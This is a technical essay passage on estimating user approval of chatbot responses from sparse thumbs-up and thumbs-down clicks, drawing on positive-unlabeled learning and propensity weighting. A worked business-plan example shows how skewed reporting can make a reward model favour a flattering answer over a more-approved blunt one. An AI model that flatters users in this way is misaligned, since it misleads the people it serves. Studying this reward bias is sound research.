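If r+/r- is the same for every output, the classifier's log-odds are all off by the same amount, so it still ranks the outputs correctly. In logistic regression, which models log-odds as a weighted sum of features plus a constant called the intercept, only the intercept changes. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves this and cites a result of Kagan that no other link between the weighted sum and the probability has this property. The error also makes no difference when the developer trains a language model with the log-odds as rewards, because it adds the same amount to every reward.

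Absolute scores are still wrong. With a reporting ratio of 8, an output that the classifier scores at 33% has 80% approval, so a rule that discards everything below 50% would throw away good responses. Changing the class balance doesn't fix this, because it adds a constant to every log-odds that need not equal the correction the reporting ratio requires. In the example log, doubling the weight of the 400 thumbs-ups to match the 800 thumbs-downs raises every log-odds by 0.69, which moves the 33% to 50%, still well below 80%.

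A constant shift preserves the ranking only if the classifier can represent the true log-odds. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented disease. Eating oatmeal multiplies the odds of the disease by about 20 for people with a family history of it, and divides them by about 150 for everyone else. The analyst fits a model that assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone. In the full population, most cases occur among people with a family history, so they dominate the fit, and the model estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds by 4. In a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, those without a family history have more influence on the fit, and the same model estimates that oatmeal cuts the odds by more than half. Subtracting the known shift from the intercept doesn't correct the estimated effect of oatmeal.

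A large reward model is more flexible than a regression with two inputs, so such a large reversal seems less likely. But reward models also simplify, especially when clicks are scarce. Logistic training gives the most weight to accuracy on outputs with probabilities near 50%, and a shift changes which outputs those are.

### A shift that depends on the prompt

Now suppose that r+/r- varies from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt. People debugging code may be quicker to complain about any bad answer than people planning a holiday. Wang and colleagues describe copying as varying in a similar way between kinds of request.

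Comparisons of scores across prompts are unreliable. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring tenth of all outputs as training examples, too few will come from topics where users complain readily. But the scores of two responses to the same prompt are shifted by the same amount, so their order is correct.

The effect of the shift depends on how the developer turns scores into rewards. If a separate reward model supplies the log-odds as the reward R(x, y), the shift adds a term that depends only on x. Z(x) cancels any such term, as Rafailov and colleagues show.

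If the reward model supplies the probability s instead, the shift doesn't cancel, because converting log-odds into a probability shrinks differences near 0% and 100%. The table compares two responses to one prompt, with approval of 80% and 50%. For three reporting ratios, it gives their scores and the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse one. The example uses β = 0.1 for probabilities and β = 1 for log-odds because the two rewards are in different units.

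| Reporting ratio for this prompt | Scores learned from clicks | Factor with probabilities as reward | Factor with log-odds as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% and 50% | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 33% and 11% | 9 | 4 |
| 38 | 10% and 3% | 2 | 4 |

When the scores are probabilities, the better response gains in every case, but by the wrong amount. The same difference in approval has a strong effect on one prompt and a weak effect on another, depending on how readily users complain. The distortion can also exaggerate the difference. At a reporting ratio of 8, responses with 95% and 90% approval get scores of 70% and 53%, so the factor is 5.7 instead of 1.6.

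Developers still have a reason to prefer probabilities. If the scores were unbiased, the average reward would be the approval rate, which is easy to interpret and may be what they want to raise. Log-odds magnify differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 99% to 99.9% approval counts as much as going from 50% to 91%. A developer who uses log-odds to cancel the shift therefore also changes the goal of training.

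The cancellation also requires a separate reward model. Methods such as KTO and BCO train the language model directly, so whether a prompt's shift still cancels depends on what replaces log Z(x).

### A shift that depends on the response

A shift does the most harm when it differs between responses to the same prompt. Suppose someone shows the model a business plan. The model could point out that the plan will lose money (the blunt answer) or praise it (the flattering answer). The rates below are invented, and each answer goes to 100,000 users.

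| | Blunt | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Approval q | 70% | 60% |
| r+ | 0.2% | 1% |
| r- | 2% | 1% |
| Thumbs-ups | 140 | 600 |
| Thumbs-downs | 600 | 400 |
| Thumbs-up share | 19% | 60% |

More users approve of the blunt answer than of the flattering one, but those who approve of it rarely give a thumbs-up, while those who dislike it often give a thumbs-down. The classifier therefore learns a score of 19% for the blunt answer and 60% for the flattering one. This puts the blunt answer 1.86 behind in log-odds, when it is actually 0.44 ahead. Training on this reward would make the flattering answer more likely, by an amount that depends on β.

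Users can prefer flattery, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests. In this example, they prefer the blunt answer by ten points, and the feedback favors flattery only because of who clicks. A developer who found users who value frankness, for instance, could still get feedback that favors flattery if those who click differ from those who don't.

Including the outputs that users didn't rate doesn't correct the ranking. A developer who scores each answer by thumbs-ups per output gets 0.14% for the blunt one and 0.6% for the flattering one. Scoring by the share of outputs without a thumbs-down gives 99.4% and 99.6%, so the flattering answer still ranks higher. Subtracting thumbs-downs from thumbs-ups also ranks it higher.

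Smaller differences in reporting can also reverse the order. Two responses change places when their shifts differ by more than their true log-odds do, and in the opposite direction. With approval of 70% and 60%, this happens once the blunt answer's reporting ratio reaches 1.56 times that of the flattering one. With approval of 70% and 68%, a factor of 1.1 is enough. Responses of similar quality are therefore easy to put in the wrong order, and they are the ones a developer most needs to compare carefully.

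Some training methods subtract a constant from the rewards. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced BCO, which trains on separate sets of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses and treats the reward as a log-odds. BCO subtracts the midpoint between the average rewards of the two sets. Subtracting the same constant from every reward can't correct a shift that differs between two answers to the same question.

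### How differences between users produce such a shift

A response-dependent shift can arise even if no individual user reports selectively. Suppose an answer can come as a table or as prose. Half of all users click on 2% of the outputs they see, regardless of whether they like them, and the other half never click.

| | Users who sometimes click | Users who never click | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
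| Approve of the table | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Approve of the prose | 50% | 90% | 70% |

Users as a whole prefer prose, but 90% of the clicks on tables are thumbs-ups, compared with 50% for prose. Every user who clicks does so at the same rate for good and bad answers, and for tables and prose. The bias appears only when the two groups are combined, because users who approve of the table are more likely to be clickers than those who disapprove, and the reverse is true for prose. The reporting ratio is therefore 0.2 for tables and 2.3 for prose.

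Any difference in taste between people who rate and people who don't can have this effect. Weighting users equally doesn't remove it, because users who never rate still have no weight. Recording more about users helps only if, within each group defined by that information, the people who rate have the same tastes as those who don't.

The log can't show which kind of shift is present. For any set of scores, the developer can attribute the differences to approval, to reporting or to a mixture, as long as no reporting rate has to exceed 100%. The counts for the business plan fit the rates in the table, where users prefer the blunt answer. They fit equally well if everyone reports at the same rate for each answer and approval is 19% for the blunt one and 60% for the flattering one. A larger log would make the classifier's estimates of the 19% and 60% scores more precise, but it wouldn't help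 the developer choose between these two explanations.

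## When reporting depends only on approval: positive-unlabeled learning and the class prior

The counts for the blunt and flattering answers fitted two explanations because each answer could have its own reporting rates. A developer can rule out most such alternatives by assuming that r+ and r- are the same for every output, so that whether a user clicks depends only on whether they approve. Few chat products will meet this condition exactly, but it is the usual starting point because most positive-unlabeled learning methods rely on it and the developer can test it with a log of both thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

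### Dividing by the reporting rate

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to learn from data such as a log that records only thumbs-ups, provided every positive case has the same chance of receiving a label. They call this condition "selected completely at random". Bekker and Davis point out that it differs from "missing completely at random", despite the similar name. Users who disapprove never produce a thumbs-up, so whether a label is missing depends on the verdict. The labels are missing completely at random only among users who approve.

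Suppose the developer trains a classifier to tell outputs with a thumbs-up from all the others. Given enough data, it learns g(x, y), the probability that response y to prompt x gets a thumbs-up. For that to happen, the user has to approve and then click, so

g = q × r+, and therefore q = g / r+.

In the example log, 400 of 100,000 outputs received a thumbs-up, so g is 0.4% on average. Approval is 80% if r+ is 0.5% but 40% if r+ is 1%, and we can't determine which is right from the thumbs-ups alone. But dividing every g by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so a developer who only wants to rank outputs can use g without knowing r+.

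The size of the differences between rewards matters as well as their order. Because g is so small, the log-odds of g are almost exactly log q plus a constant. If the developer uses them as rewards with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a response with 90% approval against one with 80% by only 1.125, whereas using the log-odds of approval would multiply them by 2.25. Without the division, training therefore favors very good responses only slightly over good ones.

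Elkan and Noto tested their correction on protein records, 2,453 from a specialized database and 4,906 from a general one. An earlier hand check had shown that 348 of the general records also belonged in the specialized database. A classifier trained with all the true labels was 96.0% accurate. One trained without the hand-checked labels and then corrected was 95.0% accurate. The best earlier method reached 94.7% and took 621 training runs instead of one.

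That test was much easier than working from a click log, because about 88% of the positive records had labels and the researchers divided by 0.88. A chat developer with r+ at 0.5% divides by 0.005, which multiplies every error in g by 200. If the classifier's estimate of g is 0.45% instead of 0.40%, estimated approval rises from 80% to 90%.

Elkan and Noto's second method counts each unlabeled case twice, once as a positive and once as a negative, and weights the positive copy by the probability that the case is positive given that it has no label. On the protein records, this was slightly more accurate than the first method, at 95.7%. For an output with 80% approval and r+ at 0.5%, the weight is 79.9%. The missing thumbs-up lowers the estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point because so few users rate.

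### A loss without negative examples

In 2014, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, put the correction into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Write p for the class prior. For any set of outputs, let L+ be the classifier's average loss if the right answer for all of them is "approved", and L− its average loss if the right answer is "disapproved". With every verdict in hand, the developer would minimize the overall loss, or *risk*:

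p × L+(approved) + (1 − p) × L−(disapproved).

A log of thumbs-ups contains no outputs that the developer knows to be bad, so the second term looks impossible to compute. But the log as a whole is a mixture of approved and disapproved outputs, so

L−(all) = p × L−(approved) + (1 − p) × L−(disapproved).

This equation gives the missing term as L−(all) − p × L−(approved). If r+ is constant, the outputs with a thumbs-up are a random sample of the approved ones and can stand in for them. The risk becomes

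p × L+(thumbs-up) + L−(all) − p × L−(thumbs-up).

The first term penalizes low scores on outputs that users liked. The second treats every output in the pool as bad, so it penalizes high scores even on the good ones. The third subtracts the penalty on those good outputs. For any fixed classifier, the total equals the true risk on average over repeated samples, so researchers call it the *unbiased risk*.

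The 2014 paper used a shorter form that works only if the two possible losses on each output add up to one. In a test on handwritten digits with a class prior of 90%, a classifier trained with such a loss misclassified 2.7% of cases. One trained with the popular hinge loss, which lacks this property, misclassified 9.9% because it labeled almost everything positive. The same three researchers later published the three-term form, which is unbiased for all the usual losses.

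### Why the risk can go negative

The third term has a minus sign, so a flexible model can lower the estimated risk by memorizing the thumbs-ups. Suppose a classifier gives the 400 thumbs-up outputs in the example log a score of 99.9% and everything else 0.1%. With the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, L−(thumbs-up) is 6.9. If p is 0.8, the third term subtracts 5.5, while the other two add only 0.03. The estimated risk is therefore about −5.5, but the true risk is about +5.5 because the classifier rejects 79,600 outputs that users approve of.

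Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, replaced the last two terms with zero whenever their sum is negative:

p × L+(thumbs-up) + max{0, L−(all) − p × L−(thumbs-up)}.

The expression after the zero estimates the loss on disapproved outputs, and a loss can't be negative. This *non-negative risk* is still only 0.0008 for the memorizing classifier, so a developer couldn't recognize the problem from its value. The non-negative risk helps during training, because when the expression drops too far below zero on a batch of examples, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again.

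Kiryo and colleagues trained a neural network to separate even from odd digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. With the unbiased risk, the training loss fell below zero while performance on new images got worse. The non-negative risk prevented both problems. Researchers still build on the two risks, as in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026). In Wang and colleagues' simulations of copying, models trained with either risk predicted users' preferences better than models trained to treat every uncopied response as bad.

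### Entering the wrong class prior

Both risks require the developer to supply p. If the developer enters the wrong value, p̂, a classifier trained with the unbiased risk and the logistic loss learns q × p̂/p instead of q. This is the same error as dividing by the wrong r+. When p̂ is too high, q × p̂/p can exceed 100% for the best outputs, and the unbiased risk then has no minimum even with unlimited data. The non-negative risk can't fall below zero, but a classifier trained with it still gives unreliable scores.

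For yes-or-no decisions, the classifier accepts an output when its approval exceeds p/(2p̂), when the correct threshold is 50%. Du Plessis and colleagues describe the same error through an *effective class prior*. The classifier makes the decisions that would be best if the class prior were

(2p̂ − p) / (2p̂ − 2p + 1).

| True class prior | Value entered | Effective class prior | Accepts outputs with approval above |
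|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 75% | 57% |
| 80% | 90% | 83% | 44% |
| 30% | 20% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 30% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| 80% | 33% | none | 120% |

An error of ten points does less harm when approval is 80% than when it is 30%. Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that a rough estimate is good enough when most cases are positive, which is encouraging for a product that most users like. But the last row shows that an estimate can be too low to use. Thumbs-ups make up 33% of the clicks in the example log, and a developer who mistakes that share for the class prior gets a classifier that rejects everything. This happens whenever the value entered is half the true one or less.

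Kiryo and colleagues tested the non-negative risk with class priors from 20% too low to 20% too high. On one of four datasets, any error hurt, and low values hurt more. On the other three, a prior 10% or 20% too high did as well as the true one or better. They suggest that a higher prior makes the correction for negative losses take effect more often, which limits overfitting. This benefit concerns only the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't justify setting the prior too high when the scores will serve as estimates of approval.

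### Estimating the class prior from thumbs-ups

The share of outputs with a thumbs-up is p × r+, so a developer who knows either p or r+ can compute the other. But the developer can't compute either from thumbs-ups alone. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* that any log would look the same if users approved of fewer outputs and some of the disapproved ones had exactly the same features as the approved ones.

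The usual solution is to assume that users nearly always approve of some recognizable kind of output. In that group q is close to 1, so the thumbs-up rate is close to r+. Bekker and Davis list several versions of this assumption, from the strongest, that good and bad outputs never look alike, to the weakest, *irreducibility*, which requires only that the distribution of disapproved outputs is not a mixture containing the distribution of approved ones. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) notes that irreducibility is hard to check, and that estimators based on it choose the largest class prior compatible with the data. If irreducibility is false, they overestimate approval.

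Suppose two thirds of the example log are recipes, with 90% approval, and one third are tax answers, with 60%. Overall approval is 80%, and r+ is 0.5% for both topics. The thumbs-up rates are then 0.45% for recipes and 0.30% for tax answers. A developer who uses the higher rate as r+ will estimate approval at 100% for recipes and 67% for tax answers, or 89% overall. The ratio between the topics is right, but every estimate is too high by a factor of 1/0.9, because users approve of only 90% of the recipes.

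Elkan and Noto prefer a different estimate of r+, the average of g over the labeled outputs, because it is less sensitive to chance. Here it does worse, since averaging over the 400 thumbs-ups gives 0.41%, which puts approval at 109% for recipes and 97% overall. The estimate is correct only if every output with a thumbs-up would have pleased every user. That assumption makes sense for proteins, which either belong in a database or don't, but two chat users can disagree about the same response.

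Garg and colleagues' Best Bin Estimation method searches for the pure group automatically. It trains a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled cases, then uses it to score held-out cases. If all the cases above a cutoff score are positive, the class prior is the fraction of unlabeled cases that score above the cutoff divided by the fraction of labeled cases that do. The method picks the cutoff where the upper confidence limit on this ratio is lowest.

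In the example, a classifier that knows only the topic ranks recipes first. Recipes make up 67% of outputs and 75% of thumbs-ups, so the estimate is 67/75, or 89% again. Garg and colleagues show that the estimate can overshoot by 1 − p times the ratio of the share of disapproved outputs above the cutoff to the share of approved outputs above it. Here that is 0.2 × (33% / 75%), or about 9 points, which is the whole error. Their image and text benchmarks usually contained a nearly pure top group. Whether a chat log has one depends on how often users disagree about even the best answers.

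A developer can also use the assumption more cautiously. If approval of recipes is between 90% and 100%, r+ is between 0.45% and 0.50%, and overall approval is between 80% and 89%. That last range is far narrower than any the log supports by itself, and the developer needs to defend only the claim about recipes and the assumption that r+ is constant.

### Uses with language models

Recent work on language models applies positive-unlabeled learning to several kinds of partial feedback. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check language models that judge which of two responses is better. The positive cases are comparisons where the judge agrees with a human, and the unlabeled cases are comparisons no human has checked.

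Their method represents each comparison by the direction from the losing response to the winning one in a reward model's internal space. It pairs unlabeled comparisons with verified ones that point in similar directions, up to a fixed share of the total, and reverses the judge's verdict on comparisons that match poorly. This share serves as the class prior. The researchers estimate it by measuring how often the judge agrees with a held-out set of human labels, rather than inferring it from positive and unlabeled cases.

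The results varied by judge. For Mistral-7B, agreement with humans rose by 8 to 26 points across six kinds of question. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by 2 to 7 points on four kinds and fell by less than a point on two. For Llemma-7B, it rose by about 3 points on two kinds and fell by 12 on another.

The choice of internal space mattered even more. With a reward model trained on human preferences, average agreement on one benchmark rose from 69% to 74%. With Gemma-300M, a general-purpose text model, it fell to 31% because the method reversed every verdict. Some of the gain may therefore come from what the reward model had already learned about human preferences. Zhang and colleagues motivate the method by saying that people review outputs selectively, but their main experiments split the human labels at random, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a self-selected sample like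 thumbs-ups.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) trains a small model using one answer per prompt from a stronger model as the positive example and the small model's own attempts as unlabeled examples. The small model scores its attempts against the stronger model's answer, and training uses only their relative scores, so the method needs no class prior. But one model's answers are not a random sample of all good answers, and good attempts in a different style may score too low. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) applies the approach to medical reports.

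### Solving for both rates with two buttons

Thumbs-downs remove the need for a group of outputs that everyone likes. In any group, the thumbs-up share is a = q × r+ and the thumbs-down share is b = (1 − q) × r-. Dividing each by its reporting rate and adding the results gives

a / r+ + b / r- = q + (1 − q) = 1.

If the rates are constant, this equation holds for every group, whatever its approval. If we plot b against a, all groups lie on one straight line, which meets the horizontal axis at r+ and the vertical axis at r-. Two groups with different approval are enough to determine the line.

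Suppose r- is 4% in the example log. The developer then sees these counts, along with the numbers of outputs:

| Topic | Outputs | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 66,667 | 300 | 267 | 0.45% | 0.40% |
| Taxes | 33,333 | 100 | 533 | 0.30% | 1.60% |

From recipes to taxes, the thumbs-up share falls by 0.15 percentage points and the thumbs-down share rises by 1.20, so the reporting ratio is 1.20/0.15 = 8. Removing the 0.40 points of thumbs-downs for recipes would add 0.40/8 = 0.05 points of thumbs-ups to the existing 0.45, so r+ is 0.50% and r- is eight times that, or 4%. Approval is therefore 0.45/0.50 = 90% for recipes and 0.30/0.50 = 60% for taxes. Both estimates are correct, even though no topic has 100% approval.

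If two groups share the same reporting rates, their counts give four equations in four unknowns (each group's approval rate, plus r+ and r-), so the counts determine approval. A larger log now makes the estimate more precise. With the counts above, chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 5 to 17 for the reporting ratio, or roughly 72% to 89% for overall approval. With a hundred times as many outputs, the range for approval shrinks to about 79% to 81%. The groups also have to differ clearly in quality. If approval were 80% in one and 78% in the other, the two points would nearly coincide, and small random errors could turn the line through them in almost any direction.

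The developer has to define the groups by something other than the clicks, such as topic. The groups can also be two versions of the model, with users assigned at random, if one version is clearly better and r+ and r- are the same for both.

### Training on thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs and silence

A developer who knows both reporting rates can weight each click by the inverse of its rate. If r+ is 0.5% and r- is 4%, each thumbs-up represents 200 approved outputs and each thumbs-down represents 25 disapproved outputs. The 400 thumbs-ups and 800 thumbs-downs then represent 80,000 approved and 20,000 disapproved outputs, which recovers the 80% approval rate.

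This raises the question of whether to use thumbs-downs at all, since the unbiased risk can estimate the loss on bad outputs from silence. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result from 2016 for comparing the two. Under some conditions on the loss and the model, and with a known class prior, learning without negative examples has the tighter guarantee if

p / √(thumbs-ups) + 1 / √(all outputs) < (1 − p) / √(thumbs-downs).

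In the example log, the left side is 0.043 and the right side is 0.007, so the 800 thumbs-downs are more useful than silence. Silence would be more useful only if there were 21 thumbs-downs or fewer. The result compares guarantees, not measured errors, but the gap is wide enough that discarding thumbs-downs to fit a standard positive-unlabeled method looks like a poor choice here.

The developer still needs the silent outputs to estimate the rates. Without them, the developer would know only that recipes got 300 thumbs-ups and 267 thumbs-downs and taxes got 100 and 533, and could not compute a or b. To use all the outputs, the developer can fit a classifier for q together with the two rates. Training maximizes the product, over all outputs, of the probability of what the user did: q × r+ for a thumbs-up, (1 − q) × r- for a thumbs-down, and 1 minus the sum of these two for silence. This extends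 the two-topic calculation to any features of the prompt and response.

*Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (2023) studies the general case, where each class has its own chance of receiving a label. If the class proportions are known from another source, the labeling rates can be found by division, here 0.4%/80% = 0.5% and 0.8%/20% = 4%. Otherwise, the method must also estimate the proportions. *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (2025) calculates how much information an analyst gains by modeling why labels are missing. The gain is largest when labels are few, the classes overlap moderately, and missingness depends strongly on the class or on how ambiguous the case is. Click logs have few labels and may well meet the other conditions, but the calculation assumes that the model of missingness is correct.

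### Testing whether the rates are constant

A third group can test whether all the topics share one pair of reporting rates. Suppose travel plans have a thumbs-up share of 0.30% and a thumbs-down share of 0.80%. The line through recipes and taxes predicts 1.60% thumbs-downs for that share of thumbs-ups. With tens of thousands of outputs, chance can't explain a gap this large, so no single pair of rates fits all three topics. Two groups are enough to rule out a shared pair if one has both more thumbs-ups and more thumbs-downs per output, because the line then slopes upward, which would require a negative reporting rate.

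Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the recipe and tax counts also fit approval of 70% and 40% if both satisfied and dissatisfied users are more likely to click on tax answers. Further topics can lie on the same line and have similar alternative explanations. If the rates vary, assuming they are constant can replace one large error with another. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, a constant-rate model estimated approval at 85% when it was 62%.

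The calculation for two groups can fail badly, as it does for the blunt and flattering answers to the business plan. The blunt answer had a thumbs-up share of 0.14% and a thumbs-down share of 0.60%, and the flattering answer had 0.60% and 0.40%. The line through these points slopes downward, as it should, and gives r+ as 1.5% and r- as 0.66%. Those rates imply approval of 9% for the blunt answer and 39% for the flattering one, when the true values are 70% and 60%. The developer would get no warning from the fit, because two points always lie on a line.

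## When reporting also depends on the output: estimating the chance of a click

The line through the blunt and flattering answers gave wrong approval rates because it is valid only when both answers have the same reporting rates. Here, users who approved of the flattering answer were five times as likely to click thumbs-up as users who approved of the blunt one. If the developer knew r+ and r- for each answer, they could correct the counts with simple weighting, but these rates are hard to estimate from the same log.

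### Weighting each click by how likely it was

Recommender systems have a similar problem, since people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply a standard remedy called *inverse-propensity weighting*. It works like the earlier weighting of clicks by the inverse of their reporting rates, but the weights can differ from one item to the next. If the *propensity* of a rating is the chance that the analyst gets to see it, then

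estimated average = (sum of rating / propensity over the visible ratings) / (number of all ratings, visible or not).

The estimate is correct on average if every propensity is right and none is zero. For the blunt answer, r+ is 0.2% and r- is 2%, so each thumbs-up counts as 500 approvals and each thumbs-down as 50 disapprovals. The 140 thumbs-ups and 600 thumbs-downs become 70,000 approvals and 30,000 disapprovals, which gives the true approval rate of 70%.

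Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on film ratings. They filled in missing ratings with a model so that every rating was known, then hid about 95%, mostly low ones. One prediction method wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star films, and another did so for the same number of four-star films. The methods' true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026, respectively. Measured on the visible ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse method looked far better. When they weighted the visible ratings using the known propensities, the estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026.

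Large weights make the estimate less stable. Chance alone typically moves a count of 140 thumbs-ups by about 12, and because each thumbs-up counts as 500 approvals, that changes the estimate by six percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of outputs can reduce this variation, but it adds a small bias. Schnabel and colleagues also show that overestimating very small propensities can help, because it limits the largest weights.

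### Why features of the output aren't enough

The log doesn't contain propensities, so the developer has to estimate them, usually by training a classifier to predict from recorded features whether a rating will be visible. Schnabel and colleagues use logistic regression and assume that, given those features, visibility doesn't depend on the rating itself.

With thumbs data, such a classifier estimates the click rate, q × r+ + (1 − q) × r-, so it gives thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs on the same output the same weight. The click rate for the blunt answer is 0.74%, so each click on it gets a weight of about 135. The weighted totals are about 18,900 approvals and 81,100 disapprovals, or 19% approval, the same as the thumbs-up share before weighting.

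These weights do correct for some outputs attracting more clicks than others. In the earlier log of 10,000 recipes and 10,000 tax answers, thumbs-ups made up only 37.5% of all clicks because tax answers drew more clicks than recipes and had a lower share of thumbs-ups. Weighting by topic raises the estimate to 44%, the average of the two topics' thumbs-up shares. This is still below the true approval rate of 75% because, within each topic, dissatisfied users are more likely to click than satisfied ones.

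*Doubly robust estimation* adds a model that predicts the missing verdicts. Let v be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, m the predicted approval, and e the estimated chance of a click. The estimate is the average, over all outputs, of

m + (v − m)/e for outputs with a click, and m for silent ones.

The second term uses the clicks to correct the predictions. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference*, an earlier draft of the paper by Wang and colleagues, explains that the estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right, and that it usually varies less than one that uses weights alone.

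But this protection doesn't help when clicks depend on approval. Write c for the true click rate of one kind of output and s for its thumbs-up share. In a large log, the doubly robust estimate for that kind is

m + (c/e) × (s − m).

If the developer estimates the click rate correctly, e equals c and the result is s. If the developer trains the prediction model on clicks, m equals s and the result is again s. For the blunt answer, the result is 19% in both cases.

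*CausalRM* (2026) applies propensities to reward models for language models. Because users tend to rate responses they feel strongly about, it reweights training examples by the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response. If that probability depends only on the prompt and response, the weights correct for some responses getting feedback more often than others, but not for satisfied and dissatisfied users giving feedback on the same response at different rates.

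Schnabel and colleagues' two tests on real data fit this distinction. In one, 290 paid workers browsed an online shop for a coat, then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. They chose which coats to look at, but they had to give a rating even when they had no strong opinion. Feature-based propensities cut the squared error on the random coats by 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093. The other test used the Yahoo! song ratings, where listeners had chosen which songs to rate. The researchers let the propensity depend on the rating, and the error fell by 48%, from 1.891 to 0.989.

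To estimate how the chance that a user rates a song depends on the rating they would give it, they compared how common each rating was among voluntary ratings and among ratings of randomly chosen songs. They used about 2,700 of the random ratings. A chat developer with only a click log can't make this comparison because the log contains no such random sample.

### Learning from thumbs-ups when r+ varies

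*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) extends positive-unlabeled learning to cases where the chance of a label varies. Its method counts each labeled example twice, once as a good output with weight 1/r+ and once as a bad output with weight 1 − 1/r+, which is negative. Each unlabeled example counts once as a bad output. Ordinary inverse-propensity weighting doesn't work here because disapproved outputs never get a thumbs-up, so their propensity is zero.

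For the blunt answer, each of the 140 thumbs-ups counts once as good, with weight 500, and once as bad, with weight −499. The good copies add up to 70,000. The 99,860 outputs without a thumbs-up also count as bad, and the negatively weighted copies reduce that total by 69,860, leaving 30,000. If r+ is the same for all outputs, this is the three-term unbiased risk from positive-unlabeled learning.

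The result is unbiased if r+ is correct for every approved output. Bekker and colleagues point out that we can't estimate r+ from the log alone if it can take any value for any output, because a missing label could then always mean either low approval or a low reporting rate. They therefore assume that r+ depends on only some of the recorded features.

Suppose r+ depends on the user's device but not on the topic or the wording of the answer. Then r+ is constant within each device, so the developer can apply the earlier methods to each device's data separately, including the comparison of topics if r- also depends only on the device.

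Bekker and colleagues fit one model for approval and another for r+, alternating between them, instead of treating every combination of features separately. They tested this on eight datasets, including forest types and newsgroup posts. They added four artificial yes-or-no features to each dataset, which set a positive example's chance of getting a label between 20% and 80%. Their method, which was given the identity of these features, predicted the true classes significantly better than two methods that assume a constant rate.

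The estimated labeling rates had a mean squared error below 0.1 on all but one dataset. That is a weak standard, since guessing 50% for every example would give an error of at most 0.09. Many of the estimates were much closer, however. A chat developer would also face labeling rates around 1% and have to decide which features affect reporting. Device and button placement are reasonable candidates. But to compare a blunt answer with a flattering one, the developer would have to assume that tone doesn't affect reporting, and in that example it does.

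### Assuming a mathematical form

Another approach lets reporting depend on every feature but restricts the shape of the relationship. Economists do this with a model that James Heckman published in 1979, for problems such as estimating what people could earn when the data include wages only for those who work. One equation describes the wage, another describes whether the person works, and their random parts can be correlated. In the standard version, these random parts follow a joint normal distribution. The estimate is more credible if some variable affects whether a person works but not the wage, because the estimate then depends less on the assumed distribution.

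Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues study a version for yes-or-no labels in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022). They assume that the log-odds of approval and the log-odds of reporting are both weighted sums of the features, with different weights. They prove that the thumbs-up rates then determine both sets of weights, but not which set belongs to approval and which to reporting. For example, if one solution gives an output 60% approval and 1% reporting, another gives it 1% approval and 60% reporting.

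To choose between them, Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that the weights for approval, including the intercept, are larger in total than those for reporting. This assumption would often be wrong for chat. A reporting rate of 0.5% corresponds to log-odds of −5.3, and an approval rate of 80% to only 1.4, so the reporting intercept alone may exceed all the approval weights together in magnitude. A developer could instead assume that reporting is rarer than approval.

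Low reporting rates cause a more serious difficulty. For three kinds of output, equally spaced on some feature such as length, both explanations in the table follow the logistic form exactly.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, if users prefer long answers | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| r+ in that case | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Thumbs-ups per 100,000 outputs | 250 | 366 | 440 |
| Approval, if users prefer short answers | 50% | 27% | 12% |
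| r+ in that case | 0.50% | 1.37% | 3.69% |
| Thumbs-ups per 100,000 outputs | 250 | 368 | 440 |

The two explanations rank the answers in opposite orders, but their predicted thumbs-up counts differ by about three per 100,000 medium-length answers, while chance alone typically moves that count by 19. Telling them apart would take tens of millions of outputs of each length. They are so close because replacing q with 1 − q and multiplying r+ by q/(1 − q) leaves the thumbs-up rate unchanged, and when r+ is small, the new reporting rate also follows a logistic curve almost exactly. Thumbs-downs don't help, because a corresponding change to r- leaves their rate unchanged too. The theorem is correct, but it gives the developer little practical help when clicks are rare.

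### Assuming that better outputs get more labels

Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, settle for ranking outputs by approval. They assume that an output with higher approval also has a higher chance of receiving a label, which *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) calls the "invariance-of-order assumption". Under this assumption, sorting outputs by their thumbs-up rate sorts them correctly by approval. The assumption holds, for instance, if r+ is constant or rises with approval, as it might if delighted users are the most likely to click.

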